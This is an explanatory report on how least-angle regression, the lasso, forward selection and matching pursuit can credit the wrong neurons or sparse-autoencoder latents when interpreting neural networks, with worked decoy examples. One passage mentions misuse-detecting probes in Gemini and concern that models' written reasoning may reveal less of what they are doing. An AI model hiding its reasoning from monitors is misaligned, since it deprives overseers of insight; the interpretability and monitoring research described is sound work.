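# Does least-angle regression, or any greedy feature selection, credit the wrong features when explaining neural networks?

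## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to the wrong feature?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Its explanations usually assign a role to some piece of the network, such as a neuron that tracks whether the text is French or one that makes the model refuse a request. Researchers mostly find these pieces by recording the network's internal numbers on many inputs and searching for the few that vary with the behaviour. Statisticians call this kind of search variable selection, and they have long known that it can pick the wrong variable when several candidates are similar.

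*Least Angle Regression* (Efron et al., 2004) introduced least-angle regression (LARS), a variable selection method that adds variables to a linear model one at a time, in order of their correlation with whatever the model does not yet explain. Methods that take the best-looking candidate at each step are called "greedy", and LARS is a cautious one. Whether such a method credits the right part of a neural network depends first on what the regression is used to explain, and interpretability researchers use two quite different kinds of regression.

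### Activations, neurons and concepts

A language model takes in words, computes long lists of numbers called activations, and puts out words (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Each activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position, which is a word or a piece of a word. The open models in Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) have activations with between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

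A neuron is a single entry of that vector, followed across inputs. Ideally, each neuron would track one concept, meaning one property of the input or of the behaviour, such as positive sentiment, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so gives each concept its own combination of neurons. Researchers still use neurons as units of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model matches a verb to its subject.

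Interpretability papers use "feature" both for a concept and for the piece of the network that tracks it, while statisticians use it for any column in a regression. This report calls the first a "concept", the second a "unit" (a neuron, or one of the learned coordinates described below) and the third a "predictor".

### Regression, probes and sparse autoencoders

Linear regression predicts one quantity, the response, as a weighted sum of others, the predictors:

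ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Least squares, the usual fitting rule, chooses the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between the actual response and the model's prediction. *Least Angle Regression* uses a diabetes data set with ten predictors as its running example. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two columns of numbers rise and fall together. People's heights in centimetres and in inches have a correlation of 1, while height and the last digit of a telephone number should have a correlation near 0.

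A linear probe is a regression of this type on activations. Tsatsos's probes use logistic regression, the variant for yes-or-no responses, to predict whether a prompt is unsafe. The training prompts come in contrasting pairs that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and a question about killing a person. On types of prompt absent from the training data, the probes ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 88 to 93 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the best text-only classifier. These probes spread their weight over thousands of neurons. A sparse probe uses only a few units, so a person or an algorithm must choose them.

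A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of units to choose from. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. In the simple version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, it turns an activation x into a code c and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

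x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each f is an atom, a fixed direction in activation space, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. Each c is a latent, a number that measures how strongly its atom is present. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the running model, the prediction for the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses that latent to complete words like "let's".

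### Two regression problems

Suppose a researcher wants to know which units are associated with refusal. Each row of the dataset is a prompt, each column holds one unit's values across the prompts, and the response variable records whether the model refused. This report calls predicting refusal from those values the prediction problem. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a typical solution, which is to train a classifier on the neurons to predict a concept, penalise the absolute size of its weights, and rank the neurons by the weights that remain nonzero.

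Now suppose the researcher has a single activation and wants to know which features it contains. In this reconstruction problem, the rows are the activation's coordinates, the columns are dictionary atoms, and the response is the activation itself. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) identifies this as an instance of sparse coding, an older signal-processing task. The problem involves no label or behaviour, so a decomposition can rebuild the activation well using atoms that may not matter for what the model does next.

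| | Prediction problem | Reconstruction problem |
|---|---|---|
| A row | one input | one coordinate of one activation |
| A column | one unit's values over all inputs | one dictionary atom |
| The response | a label or a behaviour | the activation itself |
| The coefficients | the weights of a probe | the latents for that input |
| "Correlated" columns | units that co-activate | atoms that point in similar directions |
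| An actual size | 450 rows, at least 3,584 columns (Tsatsos) | 512 rows, 4,096 columns (Bricken and colleagues) |

In both examples the columns far outnumber the rows, so many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. The fitting method selects one of these sets, usually one with few nonzero coefficients or small ones. The choice of units therefore depends on the method as well as the network.

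Columns are hard to tell apart for different reasons in the two problems. In the prediction problem, the cause is co-activation, the correlation between two units' values across many inputs. In the reconstruction problem, it is coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms of the dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two units can co-activate without having nearly parallel atoms, and vice versa.

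An invented SAE on a two-dimensional activation space has a latent for French text, with atom (1, 0), and a latent for accented letters, with atom (0, 1). The atoms are at right angles (cosine similarity 0). On four texts the French latent has the values 2, 2, 0, 0 and the accent latent has 2, 1, 0, 0, which gives a correlation of 0.90. It would be hard to tell with a probe which latent goes with some behaviour, because they differ only on the second text. But that text's activation, (2, 1), is easy to split into 2 of the French atom and 1 of the accent atom.

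In another example, a latent for Monday has the atom (1, 0) and a latent for Tuesday has the atom (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Of four texts, one mentions both days, one only Monday, one only Tuesday, and one neither. The Monday latent's values on these texts are 2, 2, 0, 0 and the Tuesday latent's are 2, 0, 2, 0, so their correlation is 0. This causes no problem for a probe. But the activation of the Monday-only text is (2, 0), and a method that scores atoms by their overlap with the activation gives Monday 2.0 and Tuesday 1.6, even though the text doesn't mention Tuesday.

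Coherence depends only on the dictionary. The neurons of one layer have none, since each is its own axis, but a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions must have some, because a space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions. Co-activation depends on the inputs as well as the units, so in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) could set the correlation between positive sentiment and scientific subject matter without changing the language model, by varying how often the two occurred together in their sentences.

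### Three ways to be wrong

"The wrong feature" can mean three things, which an invented example can illustrate. A chat model refuses some requests, and raising the value of its refusal neuron makes a refusal more likely. A second neuron, the near-copy, has a correlation of 0.99 with the refusal neuron, but nothing later in the network uses the near-copy's value. A third, the rude-words neuron, fires on insults and swearing. It plays no part in refusing, but it has a correlation of 0.5 with the refusal neuron because harmful requests in the data are often rude.

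An analyst records a refusal score for each prompt. The refusal neuron's correlation with the score is 0.600, and the rest of the score's variation is unrelated to any of the three neurons. The near-copy's correlation with the score is therefore 0.594, and the rude-words neuron's is 0.300.

*Selection error* means picking a predictor whose coefficient would be zero in the full, correctly fitted model. Once the refusal neuron is in the model, the near-copy adds nothing, so its coefficient is zero. But a greedy method chooses by the correlations in its sample. With 100 prompts and normally distributed values, sampling noise reverses the gap of 0.006 in roughly three samples out of ten, giving the near-copy the higher correlation.

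*Instability* means picking a different set of predictors when the data change slightly or the random seed changes. If the analyst draws another 100 prompts, the method may well pick the refusal neuron instead of the near-copy it picked before. With 1,000 prompts, it picks the near-copy only about one time in twenty. An analyst can observe instability by repeating the selection, but spotting a selection error would require knowing the correct model, which the analyst doesn't. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with probes that do not select units. The probes' quality varied so much with the random starting point that the paper recommends training many and keeping the best.

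*Causal error* means treating a selected unit as a driver of behaviour when changing it would not change the behaviour as claimed. It can occur without either of the other errors. Suppose the analyst recorded only one layer, and the refusal neuron and its near-copy are in another. The rude-words neuron may then be by far the best predictor among the recorded neurons, so its coefficient is nonzero even in the fullest model of that layer, and it is selected on nearly every resample. The analyst would still be wrong to conclude that rudeness makes the model refuse. Further regression on the same recordings cannot reveal the mistake, but an intervention can, because the refusals continue as before when the neuron is set to zero in the running network.

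How much a wrong attribution matters depends on the use. The near-copy works almost as well as the original in an alarm that only has to predict refusals, but it is useless to an engineer who wants to reduce them. The rude-words neuron is a poor choice even for an alarm, because it fails on requests that are rude but harmless or polite but harmful. Real probes have a similar problem. Tsatsos tested the same unsafe-prompt probes on a separate set of benign requests that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these requests, against at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to the appearance of harm. Tsatsos ran no interventions, so this result doesn't show what the models themselves use.

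For each concept, Mueller and colleagues intervened on the running model by raising the value of the SAE latent most correlated with that concept. This generally strengthened the intended concept, but it also strengthened or weakened several unrelated ones, even though the correlations had suggested that most latents belonged to a single concept.

Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has already put probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch misuse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards near-term safety work. Lindsey also describes a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly, out of concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they are doing.

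### The short answer

A good fit does not establish a cause in either the prediction problem or the reconstruction problem, and both carry a real risk of crediting the wrong feature. In the prediction problem, the risk comes largely from units that fire together on the chosen inputs, and choosing better inputs can reduce it. In the reconstruction problem, it comes from atoms that point in similar directions, and new inputs do not help unless someone also retrains the dictionary.

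Researchers seldom use LARS to study the insides of language models. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) selects neurons with the elastic net, a regression that penalises both the absolute and the squared size of the coefficients. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods of dictionary learning, a group that includes greedy searches, but chose an SAE because they wanted a method that could handle billions of activations and worried that a stronger solver might recover structure that the network itself cannot access. LARS does appear in LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. *S-LIME* (2021) notes that LIME often relies on the lasso, least squares with a penalty on absolute coefficients, and that a slight modification of LARS computes the lasso's solutions. LARS and the methods in common use mainly share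 a difficulty with correlated columns.

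## How do forward selection, forward stagewise regression and least-angle regression choose predictors?

All three methods start with every coefficient at zero. They find the predictor most closely related to the residual, change one or more coefficients, and repeat. They differ mainly in how far they move the coefficients before repeating the search.

Predictors are comparable only if they have the same scale. *Least Angle Regression* therefore shifts each one to mean 0 and rescales it to unit length, so that its squared entries sum to 1, and shifts the response to mean 0. Let X be the matrix with the predictors as columns, y the response and μ the current prediction. The "current correlations" are

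c = Xᵀ(y − μ)

To compute cⱼ, we multiply predictor j by the residual entry by entry and add up the products. Gregory and Nordman (2026), in *New explanations and inference for least angle regression*, point out that these are dot products rather than correlations, because the residual does not have unit length. The ranking is the same either way, since the residual is the same for every predictor. Each cⱼ is also the coefficient that predictor j would get in a regression of the residual on that predictor alone.

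In an invented example, two neurons are used to predict a refusal score, also scaled to unit length. Neuron 1 has a correlation of 0.49 with the score, neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.48, and the two neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Least squares on both neurons gives them coefficients of 0.349 and 0.149. All three methods reach these values, or come very close, if they run to completion. But an analyst who wants a short list of neurons stops early, and the result then depends on the method.

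### Forward selection

Forward selection picks the predictor with the largest absolute correlation with the response and gives it its full least-squares coefficient. It then picks the predictor most correlated, in absolute value, with the residual, and refits all the selected predictors together.

In the example, forward selection picks neuron 1 and gives it the full coefficient of 0.49. The residual then has no correlation with neuron 1, and its dot product with neuron 2 is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.0145. The first step has removed 97 percent of neuron 2's correlation with the score, even though neuron 2 has no coefficient yet.

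Suppose there is also a neuron 3, uncorrelated with the other two, whose correlation with the score is 0.03. Since 0.03 is more than 0.0145, forward selection picks neuron 3 next. But in the least-squares fit on all three neurons, neuron 3 has a coefficient of 0.030 and neuron 2 still has 0.149, so forward selection has passed over neuron 2 for a neuron with a fifth of its weight. *Least Angle Regression* warns that forward selection can eliminate useful predictors at the second step because they happen to be correlated with the first predictor chosen.

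"Forward selection" refers to two slightly different rules. Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, use the rule above, but note that the more traditional version adds whichever predictor reduces the squared error most. The traditional version first removes from each remaining predictor the part that the selected ones can reproduce, then rescales what is left. Removing the part of neuron 2 that neuron 1 can reproduce leaves a piece of length √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.312. After rescaling, neuron 2 scores 0.0145 / 0.312 = 0.046, which is higher than neuron 3's 0.03, so the traditional rule picks neuron 2. Two analysts who both report "forward selection" could therefore name different neurons from the same data. From here on, the term means the first rule unless stated otherwise.

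### Forward stagewise regression

Forward stagewise regression picks its first predictor in the same way but moves its coefficient only by a tiny amount ε, such as 0.01. It then recomputes the current correlations and picks again, often the same predictor:

βⱼ ← βⱼ + ε · sign(cⱼ), where j is the predictor with the largest |cⱼ|

With ε = 0.01, the method chooses neuron 1 for the first twenty rounds. Each round lowers neuron 1's current correlation by 0.01 and neuron 2's by 0.0095, so neuron 1's initial lead of 0.01 shrinks by 0.0005 a round. After twenty rounds, neuron 1's coefficient is 0.20 and both neurons have a current correlation of 0.29. The method then alternates between them, because a step for neuron 1 leaves neuron 2 slightly ahead and a step for neuron 2 restores the tie. After fifty rounds, the coefficients are 0.35 and 0.15.

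They get no closer than that, because a step of fixed size eventually overshoots. Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2015), in *A New Perspective on Boosting in Linear Regression via Subgradient Optimization*, prove that forward stagewise regression in general reaches only an approximate least-squares fit, with an error that depends on ε. They also show that it is a descent method for minimising the largest absolute current correlation. It keeps reducing whichever correlation is largest, so no predictor can get far ahead of another that is almost as correlated.

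The drawback of forward stagewise regression is that it takes a very large number of steps. *Least Angle Regression* reports a run of 6,000 steps on the diabetes data, which has only ten predictors.

### Least-angle regression

LARS came out of an attempt to skip those steps. In the example, the rounds from the first to the twentieth repeat the same step, and the alternation afterwards amounts to increasing both coefficients together. LARS uses a formula to calculate where each of these stretches ends, so it can cover each one in a single step.

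Least-angle regression begins with the predictor most correlated with the response and raises its coefficient until a second predictor has an equally large correlation with the residual. It then moves the prediction in the direction that makes equal angles with both predictors, until a third one ties with them, and so on. The predictors that have tied so far form the active set. If the algorithm runs to completion, it ends at the least-squares fit on all predictors.

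The direction comes from three formulas. Let C be the largest absolute current correlation, and let Xₛ hold the active columns, each multiplied by the sign of its current correlation so that all of them point towards the residual. Then

G = XₛᵀXₛ

A = (1ᵀG⁻¹1)^(−1/2)

u = A · XₛG⁻¹1

where 1 stands for a column of ones. G, the signed Gram matrix, is a table of the correlations among the active predictors, after the sign changes. The vector u is the equiangular vector. It is a weighted sum of the active predictors, with weights chosen so that u has unit length and the same dot product with each of them. That shared dot product is the number A, which is therefore the cosine of the angle between u and any active predictor.

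For neurons 1 and 2, G has ones on the diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere. This gives A = 0.987 and a weight of 0.506 for each neuron. The neurons' columns are 18.2 degrees apart, and u lies midway between them, 9.1 degrees from each.

What remains is how far to go. A move of length γ along u lowers every active correlation from C to C − γA, so the active predictors stay tied. It changes the correlation of an inactive predictor j from cⱼ to cⱼ − γaⱼ, where aⱼ is the dot product of that predictor with u. Setting the two equal gives the distance at which j catches up:

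γ = (C − cⱼ) / (A − aⱼ) or γ = (C + cⱼ) / (A + aⱼ)

The second fraction applies when a predictor's correlation is negative as it catches up. LARS computes both fractions for every inactive predictor and takes the smallest positive result.

At the start only neuron 1 is active, so u is neuron 1's own column, A is 1, and neuron 2's dot product with u is 0.95. The first fraction gives

γ = (0.49 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.20

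which is where the stagewise method arrived after twenty rounds. From there LARS raises both coefficients equally. With neuron 3 among the candidates, the full run looks like this:

| Step | Neuron that joins | Coefficients of neurons 1, 2 and 3 after the step | Largest current correlation after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neuron 1 | 0.200, 0, 0 | 0.290 |
| 2 | neuron 2 | 0.333, 0.133, 0 | 0.030 |
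| 3 | neuron 3 | 0.349, 0.149, 0.030 | 0 |

Forward selection took neuron 3 second, but LARS takes it last, entirely because its first step is smaller. LARS stops at 0.20 instead of 0.49, which leaves enough of the score unexplained that neuron 2, nearly as good a predictor as neuron 1, enters next. Step 2 also stops short, covering about 90 percent of the distance to the least-squares fit on neurons 1 and 2. *Least Angle Regression* shows that every step except the last stops short of the least-squares fit. An analyst who dislikes the shrunken coefficients can use LARS only to choose the predictors and then refit them by least squares, a hybrid the paper suggests.

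LARS therefore splits credit between nearly tied neurons, but not equally. Neuron 1's coefficient stays 0.20 larger than neuron 2's to the end, because the difference equals the 0.01 gap between the two correlations divided by 1 − 0.95. If sampling noise had swapped the correlations of 0.49 and 0.48, the coefficients would have swapped too. LARS is good at keeping both neurons on the list, but it has no special way to identify which of them belongs there.

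Sharing also fails when the two neurons are more strongly correlated. If their correlation is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the first fraction becomes 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.00 and the second becomes 0.97 / 1.99 = 0.487. Because the second is smaller, neuron 1 receives almost its full 0.49 before neuron 2 joins. Neuron 2 then gets a negative coefficient, although its correlation with the score is +0.48.

The formulas require that no predictor be an exact weighted sum of the others, because otherwise G may have no inverse. When there are more predictors than rows, the full set fails this condition, but LARS can still select some of the predictors. Gregory and Nordman note that if the columns all have mean 0, the maximum it can select is one less than the number of rows. On a data set like Tsatsos's, with 450 prompts and thousands of neurons, LARS could select at most 449 neurons.

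### The lasso and stagewise versions

LARS, the lasso and forward stagewise regression (with infinitely small steps) produce the same coefficient path when there are two predictors. With three or more, the paths can differ because LARS sometimes lowers the coefficient of a predictor it selected earlier.

In an invented example, an SAE has a latent for weapons, a latent for drugs and a broader latent for danger. The danger latent has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two, which are uncorrelated with each other. The correlations with the refusal score are 0.49 for danger, 0.47 for weapons and 0.37 for drugs. Least squares on all three gives coefficients of −0.05 for danger, 0.50 for weapons and 0.40 for drugs, so the broad latent adds little once the two specific ones are in the model.

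LARS starts without that information and picks danger first. Weapons joins when danger's coefficient is 0.05. The two coefficients rise together until danger's is 0.15 and weapons' is 0.10, at which point drugs joins and all three have a current correlation of 0.28. The equiangular direction now has a negative weight for danger. The two specific latents now account for what the broad one had been approximating, so danger's coefficient has to fall to keep the three correlations equal. It reaches zero when the shared correlation falls to 0.07.

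Plain LARS lets danger's coefficient pass through zero to −0.05, but the lasso can't. The lasso minimises the squared error under a limit on the sum of absolute coefficients, and *Least Angle Regression* shows that every nonzero coefficient in a lasso solution has the same sign as its predictor's current correlation. Danger's correlation is still positive, so its coefficient can't be negative. The lasso version of LARS therefore stops when a coefficient reaches zero, drops that predictor from the active set and computes a new direction from the rest. With this change, the algorithm produces the lasso solutions for every limit, as long as predictors join or leave one at a time. In the example, danger rejoins near the end with a negative correlation, and the lasso takes five steps where LARS takes three.

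The stagewise version has a different restriction. Each tiny stagewise step moves a coefficient in the direction of its current correlation, so danger's coefficient cannot fall while its correlation is positive. To reproduce this, the algorithm replaces the least-squares direction with the best direction that moves no coefficient against its correlation, as Hastie and colleagues describe. Danger's coefficient stays at 0.15 while the other two grow. It starts to fall only once its correlation is negative and as large in magnitude as the others.

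Suppose the analyst stops each version when the largest current correlation has fallen to 0.05:

| Version | Danger | Weapons | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | −0.014 | 0.429 | 0.329 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.420 | 0.320 |
| Forward stagewise | 0.150 | 0.330 | 0.230 |

All three rows use the same data, and all three versions picked the danger latent first. They differ in how easily they can reverse that choice, so the latent counts slightly against refusal in the first row, is absent from the second, and looks like a moderate contributor in the third.

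Hastie and colleagues describe what the lasso and forward stagewise regression each optimise. At every point, the lasso makes the change that reduces the squared error most per unit added to the sum of absolute coefficients. Forward stagewise regression makes the change that reduces the error most per unit of distance the coefficients travel. A coefficient that rises to 0.15 and returns to zero adds nothing to the final sum, but it has travelled 0.30. Because the stagewise method penalises that travel, its paths are smoother and it is slow to reverse an early choice.

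### How much the methods differ on real data

The diabetes data are a real example of the same pattern. LARS and the lasso select body mass index, a blood measurement labelled S5, blood pressure and then another blood measurement, S3, in that order. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports that forward selection by the traditional rule starts with the same three but then selects a different measurement, S1, and does not include S3 in its first eight picks.

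S3's coefficient changes direction when S4 enters the model and ends with the opposite sign. Hesterberg and colleagues attribute this to a strong negative correlation between S3 and S4. The lasso version drops S3 once, after all ten predictors have joined, and restores it one step later. It therefore takes 12 steps to reach the full fit, compared with 10 for plain LARS and 13 for the stagewise version. On a larger model with 64 predictors, built from squares and products of the original ten, the lasso version takes 103 steps, plain LARS 64 and the stagewise version 255.

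These detours hardly matter for prediction. *Least Angle Regression* reports a simulation that treated the fit after ten LARS steps on the 64-predictor model as the truth and added noise to produce 100 artificial responses. Each method was scored by the proportion of the true signal it recovered. LARS averaged 0.963 after ten steps, and the lasso and stagewise versions were almost identical. Forward selection peaked at 0.950 after three steps and then declined more abruptly, which the paper interprets as a sign of a "dangerously greedy" algorithm.

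The gap between 0.963 and 0.950 deserves little weight, because LARS built the true model, which probably favors LARS. It matters more that forward selection did best with three predictors when the true model had ten. It recovered 95 percent of the signal while leaving out at least seven of the predictors that produced it, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that a method has found the right set.

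### The same methods in signal processing

Signal processing uses close relatives of these methods for the reconstruction problem, and the same arithmetic applies. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.95, whose dot products with an activation are 0.49 and 0.48, behave just like neurons 1 and 2.

Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the residual, subtracts that atom's full contribution, and repeats, without ever jointly refitting the coefficients of the atoms it has picked. In the example, it gives the first atom a coefficient of 0.49 and the second 0.0145, then returns to the first and lowers it to 0.476. The corrections shrink slowly, and the second coefficient takes 54 steps to come within 0.01 of its least-squares value of 0.149. According to Freund and colleagues, matching pursuit is equivalent to LS-Boost, a statistical method, run with full-size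 steps. *Least Angle Regression* says that forward stagewise regression with steps this large becomes forward selection, but this is true only for the first step, because forward selection refits and matching pursuit does not.

Orthogonal matching pursuit adds a refit after each pick, recomputing the coefficients of all selected atoms by least squares, so it reaches 0.349 and 0.149 in two steps. This is forward selection with the first rule. Orthogonal least squares is the counterpart that uses the traditional rule, and *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Orthogonal Least Squares* (2016) describes the selection rule as the main difference between the two. Orthogonal least squares takes more computation, because at each step it calculates the effect of adding every unused atom.

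| Statistical method | Signal-processing counterpart | What it picks next | How far it steps | Does it refit? | Can it remove a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | orthogonal matching pursuit | largest absolute current correlation | to the least-squares fit | yes | no |
| Forward selection, traditional rule | orthogonal least squares | largest drop in squared error | to the least-squares fit | yes | no |
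| LS-Boost with full steps | matching pursuit | largest absolute current correlation | to the best fit for that predictor alone | no | no |
| Forward stagewise regression | none in common use | largest absolute current correlation | a fixed small amount ε | no | no, but a coefficient can rest and later reverse |
| LARS | none in common use | the next predictor to tie | until the next tie | no, it moves all active coefficients together | no |
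| Lasso version of LARS | basis pursuit | the next predictor to tie | until the next tie or until a coefficient reaches zero | no, it moves all active coefficients together | yes |

For a single activation and a fixed dictionary, minimising the training objective of Cunningham and colleagues' sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a lasso problem in which no coefficient can be negative. *Least Angle Regression* calls this the positive lasso and solves it by slightly modifying LARS so that an atom can join only when its current correlation is positive. The SAE instead computes all its latents in one pass, so they generally only approximate the solution that the modified LARS would find.

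## What happens to these methods when predictors are correlated?

When predictors are correlated, these methods can choose an irrelevant one in two main ways. It may be close to a mixture of several relevant predictors and so fit the response better than any of them alone, or it may nearly duplicate one relevant predictor and fit better by chance. Chance errors of the second kind eventually disappear with more data, but the methods will still choose a mixture that fits better than each of its components.

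### A decoy that blends two causes

Suppose that two units, x₁ and x₂, drive a model's refusal score y. Their values are independent across prompts, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and y = x₁ + x₂ exactly. A third unit has no effect on the score but tends to be active when either of the others is:

x₃ = 0.636x₁ + 0.636x₂ + 0.436e

Here e is independent noise with variance 1, so the third unit also has variance 1. Its correlation with y is 0.9. It is a decoy, because least squares on all three units gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.

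All the methods start by comparing each candidate with y separately. The covariance with y (the average product, for quantities with mean 0) is 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1.273 for the decoy. The three units have the same variance, so covariance and correlation rank them in the same order, and every method picks the decoy first. These values are for an unlimited supply of prompts, so sampling error doesn't affect the result.

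Forward selection first gives the decoy its full coefficient of 1.273, which explains 81 percent of the variance in the score. The residual has a covariance of 0.19 with each true cause, so the method next adds one of them, say x₁. After the refit, the coefficients are 0.32 for x₁ and 1.07 for the decoy, and the model explains 84 percent of the variance, whereas the two true causes together would explain 100 percent. A third step would add x₂ and reduce the decoy's coefficient to zero, but an analyst who wanted only two units would stop before that step and keep the decoy.

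LARS raises the decoy's coefficient only until x₁ and x₂ tie with it in correlation with the residual. When the coefficient is β, the decoy's correlation is 1.273 − β, and x₁ and x₂ each have a correlation of 1 − 0.636β. These are equal at β = 0.75, where all three correlations are 0.52. LARS then moves in a straight line to the least-squares fit, so the decoy's coefficient shrinks steadily and reaches zero only at the end. The lasso follows the same path because no coefficient changes sign.

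Forward stagewise regression also brings the decoy's coefficient to 0.75, but then holds it constant, as it did earlier with the danger latent's, while raising the other two to 0.46. The decoy's coefficient starts to fall only after that, when the largest current correlation has dropped from 1.273 to 0.063.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | Decoy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection, two predictors | 0.32 | 0 | 1.07 | 84% |
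| Forward stagewise, largest current correlation 0.063 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 94% |
| LARS or lasso, largest current correlation 0.063 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 99.5% |
| The true pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

No stopping point on the LARS or lasso path includes both x₁ and x₂ without the decoy. Ranking the units by coefficient would put the decoy a distant last late on the path, but first in the stagewise fit, which explains 94 percent of the variance.

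### How good a decoy has to be

If the decoy's correlation with y is r, its covariance with y is r√2, because y has a standard deviation of √2. The decoy therefore enters first whenever r is above 1/√2, or about 0.707. At r = 0.70, just below that threshold, it does not enter before the fit is complete.

The threshold drops as more units contribute. With q independent causes of equal weight, a decoy that blends them equally needs a correlation of only 1/√q. If 100 neurons contributed equally and independently to a behaviour (about the number Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement), a decoy with a correlation just above 0.1 would beat all of them.

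The general rule uses a regression of the decoy on the true causes. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the relevant predictors, and let d be an irrelevant one. The coefficients of that regression are

w = (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀd

and in the example they are 0.636 and 0.636. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that the lasso's success depends on the *irrepresentable condition*, which requires for every irrelevant predictor that

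|s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …| < 1

where each s is +1 or −1, the sign of that relevant predictor's true coefficient. In words, the relevant predictors must not be able to reproduce too much of any irrelevant one, once the signs are taken into account. In the example the sum is 0.636 + 0.636 = 1.273. For a general decoy it is r√2, so the condition fails exactly where the decoy starts to enter first.

Suppose the lasso had selected exactly the relevant predictors, with the right signs. Their current correlations would then all have the same size C, each with the sign of its predictor's coefficient. Without noise, the residual is a weighted sum of the relevant predictors, and the decoy's current correlation is C times the sum above. If that sum is more than 1, the decoy's correlation is larger than C, which is impossible for a predictor outside the lasso model, so no penalty gives the right set.

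Zhao and Yu show that if every sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the chance of recovering the right predictors and signs approaches 100 percent as the data grow, for a suitable penalty. If the condition fails, that chance stays below 100 percent no matter how large the sample is or which penalty is used. In one simulation they drew 100 random designs, each with 100 rows and 32 predictors, five of them relevant, and the condition failed in 67. Some penalty gave the right model in nearly every run when the largest sum was below 0.8, and in almost none when it was above about 1.3.

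Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gives the matching result for orthogonal matching pursuit, the signal-processing name for forward selection. His *exact recovery condition* is

‖(RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀd‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … < 1

for every atom d outside the true set. In words, if each irrelevant atom is rebuilt from the true atoms, the absolute coefficients must add up to less than 1. When this holds and the signal is an exact sum of the true atoms, the algorithm picks a true atom at every step. The argument resembles the one for the lasso. The decoy's dot product with the residual can be at most |w₁| + |w₂| + … times the largest dot product among the true atoms, so with a sum below 1 it can never come out on top.

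### Signs, sizes and a case that favours forward selection

Tropp's condition adds up absolute values, which amounts to assuming the worst combination of signs. The irrepresentable condition uses the signs of the true coefficients, so the same decoy can mislead the lasso in one problem but not in another. Zhao and Yu demonstrate this with a decoy whose coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are both 2/3. When the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the sum is 4/3, and in a sample of 1,000 the lasso selects the decoy first and never returns its coefficient to zero. When the true coefficients are −2 and 3, the two terms cancel, and the lasso leaves the decoy out if the penalty is suitable.

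What forward selection picks also depends on the sizes of the coefficients, which the irrepresentable condition does not involve. Suppose the earlier score were y = x₁ + 0.3x₂, with the same decoy. The covariances with y are now 1 for x₁, 0.3 for x₂ and 0.83 for the decoy. Forward selection picks x₁ first and removes all of its contribution. The residual is 0.3x₂, whose covariance is 0.3 with x₂ and 0.19 with the decoy, so forward selection picks x₂ next and finds the right pair in two steps.

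LARS and the lasso get this case wrong. When the coefficient of x₁ has risen only to 0.47, so much of x₁'s contribution is still in the residual that the decoy is as correlated with the residual as x₁ is. The decoy enters before x₂ and leaves only when the fit is complete. The small steps that help LARS keep a useful correlated predictor also let a decoy enter.

Forward selection can still succeed on some responses when Tropp's condition fails. Tropp proves only that if the condition fails for a set of atoms, and no other equally small set can build the same signals, then the algorithm fails on some signals built from those atoms. In the decoy example above, it fails when x₁ and x₂ have equal weights. When both weights are positive, it succeeds if the smaller is less than 57 percent of the larger.

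*Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) proves that Tropp's condition also guarantees that forward selection by the traditional rule picks the right atoms. The paper then shows that in some dictionaries orthogonal matching pursuit never recovers certain sets of atoms, whatever their weights. Methods that penalise absolute coefficients can fail in the same way. The traditional rule does not, though it still picks the decoy first when y = x₁ + x₂, because its first pick is the same as orthogonal matching pursuit's.

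### Decoys that the analyst creates

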